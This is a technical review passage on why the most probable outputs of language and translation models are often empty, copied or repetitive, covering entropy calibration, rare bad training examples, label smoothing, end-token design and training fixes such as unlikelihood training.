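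The problem gets worse over a long text, because the model continues from its own odd words. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy per word rose as generation continued, in both GPT-2 and an older recurrent model.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found the same drift in newer models. They tested four families with up to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. For each model and dataset, they compared the entropy over 5,000 generated texts with the log loss on 5,000 human-written ones. The log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text, but the entropy was much higher and kept rising.

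According to the fitted trends, making a model ten times larger reduces the gap by only about 11% for the two datasets of ordinary text, but by half for code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. In their simplified theory, a model goes wrong when it generates a word that it saw only once in training. More data makes some rare words familiar but also introduces new ones. Because language has a particularly long tail of rare words, the chance of generating a word seen only once falls slowly as the training data grows. With the word frequencies they measured in stories, ten times as much data would lower that chance by only about a fifth. For code, which has a shorter tail, it would fall by more than half. The measured trends are close to these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the relation.

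This evidence makes the reply credible for models trained only to predict text. The reply explains why truncating the distribution improves on plain samples, and why larger models still needed truncation. But excess entropy doesn't explain where the ratings peaked. In the Mirostat experiment by Basu and colleagues, GPT-2's plain samples carried about as much information as the human continuation, so the model's entropy was hardly too high. Raters still preferred generated text that was much more predictable.

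If a weak model's surprising words are often mistakes, its best text might carry less information than human text. The level of information at which quality peaks should then move toward the human level as models improve, but no one appears to have tested this with ratings of texts from successive models.

Ahmed and Singh based a decoding method on excess entropy. For each candidate token, the method estimates the entropy H of the next several tokens and multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−αH), where α is a constant fitted to human text or to the output of a larger model. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but the text after one has an entropy of 2 and the text after the other has an entropy of 6. With α = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40 after they are rescaled to sum to 1.

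They describe the method as avoiding both repetition and gibberish. But with a single positive α, the formula always favors the more predictable continuation, so it can correct the average entropy without preventing loops. In creative writing and summarization, language models acting as judges preferred its output to that of top-k and nucleus sampling. The method also did better on mathematics problems. These results support looking ahead when choosing a token, but they don't show that human readers prefer text with a calibrated entropy.

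The reply no longer works for the largest chat models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy and raises its log loss on human text, and that the largest models end up with too little entropy. A plain sample from such a model is already more predictable than human writing, so excess entropy can't explain its faults.

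## Rare bad examples in the training data

A translation model's most probable output is often no text at all. A shortage of information may explain why probable text is dull, but it doesn't explain these empty outputs. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a few bad examples in the training data can make a bad output the most probable one, even if the model has learned the data perfectly. A bad output that nearly always takes the same form, such as an empty translation, can be rare and still be more probable than any single good output. They call such outputs low-entropy distractors.

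Other researchers had mostly blamed errors in the model or the tiny probability of the mode. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes an explanation that combines the two, in which the most probable texts have so little probability that small errors in the model's estimates determine which ranks first. In that case, more accurate models should have better modes. But if distractors are the cause, greater accuracy may not help, because the model learns the bad examples too.

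In this argument, a perfect model gives every text the probability that the text has in the process that produced the data. This is different from memorizing the data. For example, a Spanish–English data set may contain "Hola." only once, translated as "Hello.", but a perfect model would also give some probability to "Greetings." and "What's up?".

### How rare a bad example can be

Suppose a prompt has N equally probable good outputs. In a fraction ε of cases, something goes wrong when the data is collected, and one of K equally probable bad outputs replaces the good one. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/K. The bad outputs are more probable when

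ε/K > (1 − ε)/N.

Multiplying both sides by NK gives εN > K − εK, so the mode is bad when

ε > K/(N + K).

Yoshida and colleagues work through two cases, each with ten bad outputs. A short sentence with 20 good translations has a threshold of 10/30, so its mode stays good until a third of the training examples are bad. For a scientific abstract, they suppose 2¹⁰⁰ good versions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

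If one abstract in a trillion is bad, each of the ten bad outputs has a probability of 10⁻¹³, about 10¹⁷ times that of any good abstract. A search for the most probable output would always return a bad one, while random sampling would produce one about once in a trillion draws.

Each choice between two wordings doubles the number of good outputs and roughly halves the threshold. With a single bad output, the threshold is about one in a thousand after ten such choices and one in a million after twenty. This fits the results of exact search, where the most probable output was empty more often for longer inputs, even though the empty output became less probable.

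Real outputs are not equally probable, so the threshold depends on the probability of the most probable good output, not on the number of good outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of a sentence with four slots, each filled by either one common word with probability 10% or one of 90 rare words with probability 1% each. There are about 69 million possible sentences, but the most probable one has a probability of one in 10,000, so a distractor would have to be about that common to become the mode.

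The most probable sentence in this example consists of the four common words, while two thirds of all sentences contain none of them. A mode can therefore be bland even when the data contains no bad examples, so distractors can't be the only cause of dull text. Whether blandness matters depends on the text's purpose. *Making the Most of your Model* suggests that the most standard wording may suit a technical manual but not a novel.

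The same work extends the argument to chat models trained on human ratings. In its example, a user asks for a sonnet, and 2¹⁰⁰ different sonnets would be equally good. Raters occasionally give the refusal "I can't." top marks by mistake. The refusal stays less probable than each sonnet only if the chance that the model writes the refusal, multiplied by the chance that a rater misjudges it, is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At least one of these chances would have to be below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

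Real chat models produce much less variety than this example assumes. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for 20 sonnets in July 2023, 18 began with "Upon". A model that writes nearly the same sonnet every time gives that sonnet a much higher probability, so a refusal is less likely to be the mode.

### Errors that spoil samples but not the mode

Some kinds of bad data have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sample from a perfect model of these stories contains ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the probability that every word is misspelled.)

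The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is at least nine times as probable as any particular misspelling. Such errors can combine in a vast number of ways, so each misspelled story is very improbable.

The usual sampling methods reduce scattered errors, but search has no equally general protection against distractors. Length normalization helps against empty and very short outputs, but not against copies of the source sentence, which are about as long as translations. If the text is long enough, a copy can be more probable than any single good translation, even if the model copies its source only once in a billion times.

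*Making the Most of your Model* proposes that a decoding method should produce good text from a perfect model of the training data. Searching for the most probable text fails this test when the data contains distractors, and plain sampling fails it when the data contains scattered errors. A method that fails may still be useful, since real models have errors of their own that it might correct.

### Copied sentences in translation data

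Real translation data contains distractors. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, has 1.9 million German–English pairs, and in roughly 7,400 of them (about 0.39%) the English translation is empty. *Making the Most of your Model* calculates that, at this rate, about eight either-or choices of wording are enough to make the empty translation more probable than any single good one.

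That calculation assumes that long and short sentences are equally likely to have an empty translation. Half of the German texts with an empty translation are no longer than 35 characters, so a well-trained model might learn that empty translations are rarer for long sentences. But they would have to be much rarer. If a 500-character translation involves just one choice between two equally likely options every 25 characters, the empty translation will be the mode unless its probability is below about one in a million.

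Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, plotted the probability of sampled French translations against their BLEU scores. For one sentence, a cluster of samples had very high probability but very low BLEU. These samples copied the English source almost word for word. In the two standard training sets the researchers examined, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations shared at least half of their words with the source.

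To measure the effect, Ott and colleagues took 270,000 English–German pairs that contained no copies and replaced a chosen share of the German translations with copies of the English source. They trained a model on each version and tested it with several beam widths. With 1% copies, beam search with a width of 20 lost 3.3 BLEU points. With 10% copies, the score fell by more than half at every width except a width of 1, which is greedy decoding.

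The probabilities of individual words explain why wide beams did worse. In an English–French model, the first word of a copy had a low probability, close to the rate of copying in the data. After about three words, each further word was almost certain. Only a wide beam keeps the copy as a candidate until its total probability exceeds that of the translations, as with the picture credit in the earlier example.

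Ott and colleagues also tried removing the copies. With the small, clean data set, translations improved as the beam got wider. With a full set of 5.9 million pairs, wide beams lowered quality much less if the researchers filtered out poor pairs before training, or discarded any output that overlapped with its source by half or more. Doing both worked best. Since adding copies had made wide beams worse, these results are strong evidence that copies cause part of the decline.

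Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, compared copies with other kinds of bad data. They added bad pairs to a clean German–English training set, in amounts from 5% to 100% of its size. Without them, the model scored 27.2 BLEU.

| Added pairs | 5% added | 20% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| German source copied as the translation | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
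| Translation of a different sentence | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Translation with its words shuffled | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |

A small number of copied source sentences did far more damage than a large number of mismatched or shuffled translations, as the distractor argument predicts. A source sentence has only one exact copy, but a mismatched translation could be almost any sentence, and the words of a translation can be shuffled in many ways, so no single mismatched or shuffled output becomes very probable.

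When the added copies amounted to 20% of the clean data, they made up one sixth of the training pairs, but 60% of the model's translations were exact copies of the source. Khayrallah and Koehn suggest that the model overfitted the copied examples. An older phrase-based system trained on the same data produced at most one exact copy in the whole test set, so the damage depends on the kind of model as well as the data.

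Beam search is also partly responsible for the copying. In Müller and Sennrich's copying experiments, minimum Bayes risk decoding beat beam search by more than 10 BLEU points in Arabic–German translation when 5% to 25% of the training examples were copies. The models could therefore still translate well, even though their most probable outputs were often copies.

### Errors in the data and errors in the model

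Ott and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that a perfect model could return a copy if no good translation was more probable than copying. But their own models were imperfect in that, when the training data contained few copies, they produced too few exact copies when sampled, and also produced partial copies that were not in the data.

The models also spread probability over too many translations. Ott and colleagues found that pairs of human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU score of 44.5 for French. Pairs of samples from the model scored only 28.6, so the samples were much less alike. This spread lowers the probability of each good translation, which makes it easier for a distractor to become the mode. Bad data and an imperfect model can therefore combine to produce a bad mode when neither would do so alone.

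Ordinary filtering doesn't solve the problem. Stahlberg and colleagues filtered their translation data by language and length, which should have removed most copies and empty translations. BLEU still fell sharply when they used wide beams.

*Making the Most of your Model* suggests that filters miss translations that break off early. In Europarl, for example, a German sentence saying that the lyrics continue is translated only as "And". A model trained on enough truncated translations can reasonably give an empty translation some probability, even if its training data contains no empty ones. Yoshida acknowledges that this is strictly an error by the model, although he describes it as incorrect generalization from the data. So the argument about perfect models can't explain every empty mode.

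### More acceptable answers

If the share of bad examples stays the same, modes should get worse as the number of good outputs grows. The earlier comparison of translation with grammar correction fits this prediction, since wide beams harmed only translation. Stahlberg and colleagues also found more search errors where human answers varied more, even among sentences of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

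However, translation data and grammar data may contain different amounts and kinds of bad examples. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) avoided this problem by varying the number of acceptable answers within one data set. Riley and Chiang used transcribed TED talks, with about 206,000 German–English and 231,000 Chinese–English training pairs, and removed the copies.

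Riley and Chiang then cut each source sentence to a percentage of its length, from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points, but left the English translation whole. They trained a separate model for each step, with the same architecture and settings. The first few words of a sentence could continue in many ways, so a model given only those words has many more acceptable outputs. The English texts, including any bad ones, were the same at every step.

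As the source got shorter, the beam search outputs differed more in length from the human translations, and wider beams made the outputs shorter. The outputs also repeated themselves more. Given only the first tenth of a sentence about life expectancy in New Delhi, the model wrote "a child" eight times in a row. With the full source sentence, there was almost no excess repetition.

Riley and Chiang also drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. The samples were about as long as the human translations and repeated words no more often, no matter how much of the source was missing. As in the distractor argument, the faults appeared in the search output but not in typical samples from the model.

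The growing length bias is the best evidence here for distractors, because the share of bad English texts stayed constant while the number of acceptable outputs increased. The loops are harder to explain this way, since TED talks presumably contain few of them. *Making the Most of your Model* points out that another repetition can be very probable at each step while ending the text becomes less and less probable. A loop can therefore trap a step-by-step search without being the most probable complete text.

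A second experiment by Riley and Chiang appears to count against the argument. They increased the models' entropy with label smoothing, a training method that moves some of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. Beam search outputs didn't become noticeably shorter or more repetitive. They conclude that higher entropy alone can't cause these faults.

But entropy is a poor measure of how easily a distractor can become the mode. If label smoothing takes a tenth of the probability from every correct token, a good 20-token translation becomes about eight times less probable. Removing most of the source sentence can reduce the probability of each acceptable output far more, because it can make many more outputs acceptable. Label smoothing raises entropy largely by giving a little probability to a huge number of bad texts, none of which is likely to become the mode. The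 result therefore rules out entropy as a sufficient cause, but it doesn't rule out distractors.

Riley and Chiang suggest that the models make too little use of context. They note that even a model that ignores context, based only on how common each word is, would give the empty text its highest probability and produce loops under greedy decoding. The model would then have learned this fault without copying it from bad examples.

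### Searching past the bad outputs

*Making the Most of your Model* compares the problem to predicting the next frame of a television program. A damaged cable adds noise to every frame, and one frame in 1,000 is lost, leaving a black screen. A random sample from a perfect model is usually a noisy picture. Searching for the most probable frame removes the noise, but if there are more than 1,000 equally probable pictures, the search returns a black screen every time. The solution is to search for the most probable frame that isn't black.

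For text, this means searching for a conditional mode, the most probable text among those with a stated property. This search can also test the distractor argument. If the only problem is that distractors are more probable than good texts, the most probable text left after excluding them should be good, but if the model's probabilities are unreliable for highly probable texts in general, the search will find another bad one.

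Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on their Chinese–English translation model and required an output of a fixed length. They stopped at 12 tokens because this is slower than searching for the overall mode. A text of the required length is usually less probable than the mode, so the program can discard fewer partial texts. The table shows the results for a headline about bomb blasts that killed four people at Thai tourist sites.

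| Required length | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 10 tokens | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | −10.63 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The 12-token translation is nearly complete and about a fifth as probable as the empty one. For ten randomly selected sentences whose most probable translation overall was empty, the most probable 12-token translation was grammatical in eight cases and contained a loop in none. The human translations of these sentences were 25 to 35 tokens long, so a 12-token version had to leave something out.

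The version of GPT-2 that finished short stories did even better. All 30 randomly chosen fixed-length endings were grammatical and relevant. For a story about a girl who watches the night sky, the most probable seven-token ending was the one the human author had written, "Sarah loved her new telescope."

A badly chosen length can create new faults. When the researchers required 12 tokens for a short Chinese sentence meaning "Now I'm your family", the model added a "#" at each end.

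#### Guiding beam search with a classifier

For longer texts, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a partial text will have the desired property when finished. At each step, the search adds the logarithm of this estimate to the partial text's log-probability. If the classifier is accurate, then by Bayes' rule the sum ranks partial texts by their probability given that the finished text has the property.

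Suppose one partial text has a log-probability of −2 but only a 5% chance of leading to a good answer, while another has −3 and a 60% chance. Their scores are −5.00 and −3.51, so the second ranks higher. The search replaces the classifier's estimate at every step, so each score includes only the latest one.

They first used the method to produce translations of a set length. For comparison, they ran ordinary beam search but prevented it from ending the text early and cut it off at the required length. When the required length matched the human translation and the beam width was 5, guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, compared with 26.4% for ordinary search. Its translations also scored higher on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (63.9 versus 59.9), and about the same on BLEU.

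The ordinary search often reached the length limit in mid-sentence. For a remark that rain doesn't help, it stopped at 16 tokens with "Andrada said: 'It's raining that doesn't". Guided search produced "Andrada said: 'It does not help improve the situation.'", which was about 9,000 times as probable and clearly better.

The second experiment used LLaMA-7B. Its bad modes included copied prompts as well as empty answers, so fixing the length would not have excluded them all. Instead, the researchers scored LLaMA's answers to 14,000 instructions with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then trained the classifier to predict whether an answer would be non-empty and score above a cutoff. Only 17.6% of the answers met both conditions.

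They then compared guided and ordinary beam search on 248 new instructions, with a width of 5.

| Judge | Preferred guided search | Tie | Preferred ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

Guidance also improved answers when ordinary beam search did not give an empty one. In these cases, the reward model scored the guided answer higher 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time. But the same reward model labeled the classifier's training data, so its scores are weaker evidence than the human ratings, which the researchers did not break down this way.

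Besides penalizing empty or copied text, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that people would find helpful. Guided search may therefore have done better simply because these scores contained information about quality that LLaMA's probabilities lacked. A classifier trained only to recognize degenerate answers would allow a cleaner test. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment suggestive.

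The fixed-length experiments are better evidence that high probability and high quality can coincide, because length indicates little about quality beyond whether a text is too short or too long. But the exact searches covered only short outputs, and the guided translations used the lengths of human translations, whereas a working system would have to predict the length. The results also don't imply that the more probable of two reasonable answers is better, and Zenn and Geiping's tests of recent models suggest that it often isn't.

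## Faults the model learns: short outputs and repetition loops

Bad examples in the data can't explain every bad mode. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty side from a German–English training set and trained a translation model on the rest. The model still returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 test sentences at a beam width of 512. An alternative to the distractor argument is that training itself causes a model to assign too much probability to certain kinds of bad text. If so, changing the training but not the data should reduce the fault.

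### A small leak at every step

Suppose a translation needs 40 tokens, and at every step before the end the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001. About 96% of plain samples still reach full length, because 0.999⁴⁰ is 0.96. But the empty translation has a probability of 0.001, which is far higher than that of any single 40-token translation. In one of Shi and colleagues' models, human translations had an average log-probability of −0.40 per token. A 40-token translation with that average has a total log-probability of −16, or a probability of about one in nine million, so the empty translation is almost 9,000 times as probable.

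The same arithmetic applies to a translation that breaks off halfway. The full version is more probable only if the product of the remaining token probabilities is larger than the end-of-text probability at the break. The table shows how small the end-of-text probability must be for the average of −0.40 and for the lower average of −0.51 that Shi and colleagues measured with label smoothing.

| Tokens still to come | Limit at −0.40 per token | Limit at −0.51 per token |
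|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 160 |
| 20 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 720 million |

The end-of-text probability has to stay below these limits and then jump to nearly one when the sentence is complete. *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho, 2021) argues that models struggle to cover such a wide range because training treats the end-of-text token like any other. The paper checked every point at which a human translation could break off. At 34% to 56% of these points, the models tested gave stopping early a higher probability than finishing the translation.

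*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, by Murray and Chiang, gives the example of a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, so a better translation could win only if its total log-probability stayed above that. The correct translation had already dropped that low by its third token. Murray and Chiang trace the problem of short outputs to label bias. Once a model has overrated an opening, later probabilities can't correct the mistake, because the probabilities of all continuations must add up to one.

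At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the Russian–English outputs were empty. A fixed reward for each word, worth 0.56 units of log-probability at this width, undid most of the damage. Its success doesn't show why the model favoured short outputs, because the reward adjusts the outputs' scores without changing the model.

### Softened targets

Label smoothing is meant to keep translation models from becoming overconfident. It typically lowers the target probability of the correct token from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary.

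Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, calculate how label smoothing affects a model that fits the softened targets perfectly. Each token lowers a translation's log-probability by about 0.105 (the logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105). With a vocabulary of 32,000, every token, including the end-of-text token at the first step, has a probability of at least 0.1/32,000. A translation of more than 121 tokens is therefore less probable than the empty one, even if the model is as certain as it can be of every word.

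Smoothing lowers the probability of shorter translations too, but in Shi and colleagues' example it lowers that of a good 20-word English translation much more. The good translation's log-probability falls from about −8.0 to −10.2, while that of the empty translation falls only from −8.94 to −9.41, which makes the empty translation the more probable of the two.

Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, compared smoothing with a change in the opposite direction. A model's usual final step, softmax, gives every token some probability. They replaced it with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero, and trained the model with a matching loss. The table shows how often the empty text was more probable than the output of beam search with a width of 5.

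| Translation | Softmax with label smoothing | Softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 22.2% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Japanese–English | 34.8% | 23.1% | 0.03% |
| Romanian–English | 54.0% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

The entmax models also translated slightly better than the softmax models trained without smoothing, so their longer outputs did not come with worse translations. This is strong evidence that a model's design and training matter, because the sentence pairs were the same for every model.

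Smoothing is only part of the cause. Shi and colleagues' German–English model returned an empty translation for 43% of the test sentences even without it. Liang and colleagues found that leaving out smoothing raised English–German BLEU from 37.2 to 38.2 at a beam width of 200, but made almost no difference for Czech or French. Even without smoothing, the English–German score fell from 40.3 at a width of 4 to 38.2 at a width of 200, so most of the decline remained. These results make it less surprising that Riley and Chiang saw no clear effect of smoothing on the length of beam search output.

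Liang and colleagues also tried to undo the smoothing after training. They subtracted a constant from every token's probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. In theory the constant should be 0.1/32,000, but at a width of 200 a value a thousand times larger worked best for English–German, raising BLEU from 37.2 to 39.3. That value deletes every token with a probability below about 0.3%, which would include the first word of many rare distractors, so either explanation could account for the improvement.

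### One end token for every length

An end-of-text token never comes first in training data without empty translations, so a model should give it one of the lowest probabilities of any first token. Shi and colleagues' German–English model without smoothing gave it a probability of about one in 7,600, compared with about one in a trillion for the least probable word in the vocabulary.

They suggest this happens because the model uses the same token to end texts of every length. The model computes a token's probability by comparing its current internal state with a list of numbers that represents the token. This list is the same at every position, so a token that ends millions of sentences keeps some probability even where no sentence has ended.

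To test this, Shi and colleagues introduced 512 different end tokens, one for each length. A translation of seven tokens, for example, had to end with the seventh of these, and the empty translation had to end with one that had never appeared in training. The share of empty German–English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, but removing smoothing entirely had only lowered the share to 43%, so the separate tokens probably caused most of the drop. The outputs at a beam width of 512 were still only 74% as long as human translations, and the researchers did not compare their quality.

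In another experiment, they kept only the English–German training pairs whose translation had one of the more common lengths for its source length. When the lengths they kept covered half of the translations, empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1%. Pairs of unusual length evidently make a model unsure when to stop, and the shared end token may extend this uncertainty to a length of zero. Some of those pairs probably had truncated translations like those in Europarl, so bad data may also have contributed to the empty outputs.

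Kulikov and colleagues added a penalty to the training of existing models, without changing the data or the end token. The penalty applies at each point in a human translation where the model gives stopping a higher probability than the rest of the translation, and it grows with the difference between the two log-probabilities. The share of such points fell from 34% to 3% in the best case and from 56% to 17% in the worst, while the models' perplexity on human translations barely changed. Two models can therefore predict human text about equally well but differ greatly in the probability they give to unfinished sentences, and ordinary training does little to correct this probability when it is too high.

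With a strong enough penalty, output length hardly depended on beam width. Wide beams then lost less BLEU, but still did worse than narrow ones.

### Fluent but unrelated translations

Some of the remaining damage comes from outputs of normal length that are unrelated to the source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on other subjects. The model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

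They attribute this to exposure bias. In ordinary training, a model always continues human-written text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes and may rely too heavily on the preceding words. On unfamiliar subjects, the model gave random medical sentences a lower probability than correct translations for the first few tokens, but about the same probability after that. A wide beam can keep a bad opening long enough for it to end up in the chosen output, as with the picture credit in the earlier example.

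Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch. The model generates several translations of a training sentence, and training raises the probability of those that score better against the human translation.

| Training | BLEU, width 4 | BLEU, width 50 | Unrelated outputs, width 4 | Unrelated outputs, width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2 | 9.4 | 33% | 39% |
| With minimum risk training | 12.0 | 10.9 | 26% | 32% |

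The drop from widening the beam shrank from 1.8 to 1.1 points, so exposure bias seems to cause only part of the decline.

### How a loop becomes cheap

The typical fault in open-ended writing is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase repeats. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, even those made of random words.

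Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more closely in a model about the size of GPT-2 Large, trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random word generator, and repeated each sentence up to 100 times. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after a single "I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it leveled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which makes loops more likely under greedy decoding and beam search, since both favor such sentences.

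To illustrate the effect on a text's total, suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.2 the first time the sentence appears, 0.5 the second, 0.8 the third and 0.98 after that.

| Copy of the sentence | Log-probability of this copy | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −16.1 | −16.1 |
| 2nd | −6.9 | −23.0 |
| 3rd | −2.2 | −25.3 |
| 10th | −0.2 | −26.7 |

A hundred tokens of new text at a probability of 0.2 each would have a log-probability of −161. Even at 0.7 each, the total would be −35.7, well below that of the loop. Only the first two or three copies in a loop lower its log-probability much, so the loop's advantage grows with the length of the text.

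Part of this behavior is sensible. Someone who has read the same line ten times should expect an eleventh, because the text is probably a chorus or spam. Names and technical terms also recur in good articles, so a model needs to be able to copy them. The loops are a fault because a search can start one where no person would. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

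### Training a model not to repeat itself

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that the ordinary training objective is itself at fault. It rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability but puts little weight on which token ranks first, which is all that greedy decoding uses.

Their method adds a loss term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. For a token with probability p, the term is −log(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is 0.1 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. At the token level, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. At the sequence level, the model writes a 100-token continuation by greedy decoding, and the loss applies to every token in a repeated phrase. The sequence-level version needed only 1,500 training updates.

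The researchers tested the method on Wikipedia text with a model much like GPT-2. They measured what share of the four-word sequences in a continuation had already occurred in it.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam width 10 | Different words used, beam width 10 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 9,500 | 25.6 |
| Token level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 11,700 | 26.9 |
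| Token and sequence level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 19,100 | 26.7 |
| *Human text* | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Before the change, beam search repeated itself more than greedy decoding. Afterwards it repeated itself less and used almost as many different words as human writers. The model became slightly worse at predicting human text, as measured by perplexity.

Crowdworkers also compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. When both models used beam search, they chose the retrained model's text over the ordinary model's 82% of the time. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, they chose the retrained model's beam-search text 59% of the time, which was not a statistically significant lead. In a smaller test, other language researchers chose it 83% of the time, which was a significant lead. Good training can therefore make highly probable text competitive with sampled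 text, at least for short passages.

Xu and colleagues tested the same method but found that its continuations often drifted away from the prompt and that the probability of a sentence still rose with each copy. Their own method, DITTO, trains the model on deliberately repeated sentences and penalizes it unless each token's probability in a copy is half what it was in the copy before. After this training, the probability of a sentence dropped quickly as the copies accumulated.

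MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. For greedy decoding, DITTO raised the MAUVE score from 0.34 to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for unlikelihood training at both levels. Nucleus sampling from the ordinary model still scored higher, at 0.94. DITTO also improved perplexity from 25.7 to 24.3, which suggests that the ordinary model's preference for copying was a real prediction error.

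### Copying circuits and recent models

Xu and colleagues did not study how the network produces the effect. Later work suggests that induction heads contribute to it. These are parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes neurons in the middle layers that detect repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers that strengthen the copying. It cites work that treats repetition as a fallback when a model can't identify a plausible continuation.

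The training data still matters, but through repetition rather than distractors. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and in generated text. When they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer. They argue that other remedies, including those that target the training objective, work because they penalize repetition in the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) connects this account to induction heads, citing evidence that repetition in the data affects whether they form at all. A model could therefore learn copying from ordinary, useful repetition and then copy where it shouldn't.

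*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that several instruction-tuned models loop little, but that severe looping has returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The paper suggests that these models fall into loops easily because their training texts often include repeated checks of earlier steps. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping and 50 normal outputs and found that attention concentrated on high-entropy tokens just before a loop began. This fits the idea that models repeat themselves when uncertain, although the shift in attention may not cause the loop.

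Larger models also get stuck in repetition loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), the exact repetition of a short phrase was most visible in the two largest models described, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The usual remedy, a decoding rule that lowers the score of words already used, can damage good text. At a high setting, it changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The paper's method instead edits a few selected weights in the model.

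### Errors of the model and errors of the data

Learned faults explain loops better than data noise does, because loops are common in search output but very rare in human text. Learned faults also explain why a model produces empty translations even when its training data contains none, although data with irregular lengths makes the problem worse. Short outputs gain a larger advantage as inputs get longer, which fits both explanations.

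Data noise better explains copied source sentences and placeholders such as "nooutput". A model is unlikely to produce such specific outputs without examples in its training data, and adding copies to that data makes copied outputs more common.

However, a successful change in training doesn't always prove that the original model was wrong. GPT-2's plain samples ended in loops about as rarely as human texts did, so the model did not give loops too much probability in total. That probability was concentrated in a few texts that a search could find. Unlikelihood training also penalizes repetition, which adds information about quality that ordinary training on text does not supply directly. The improvement in beam search shows that quality need not fall at high probability, but the retrained model's probabilities now reflect this penalty as well as how often people would write a text.

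## Tasks whose answers can be checked

Math problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice exams can be graded without human raters. A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code, and a correct solution gets full marks even if it is dull. Boredom therefore can't explain a decline in scores at high probability on these tasks. The other explanations still could, because a model's most probable text can be wrong as well as dull. Models usually write out their reasoning before the answer, so thousands of different texts can end in the same right answer, and the most probable text may not be one of them.

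### Across prompts and within a prompt

Zenn and Geiping studied models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families with at most about eight billion parameters. They tested the models before and after post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions. The eight decoding methods were low-temperature sampling, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, a sampler that drops every token below a fixed probability, beam search, best-of-N, and two samplers that aim at the power distribution.

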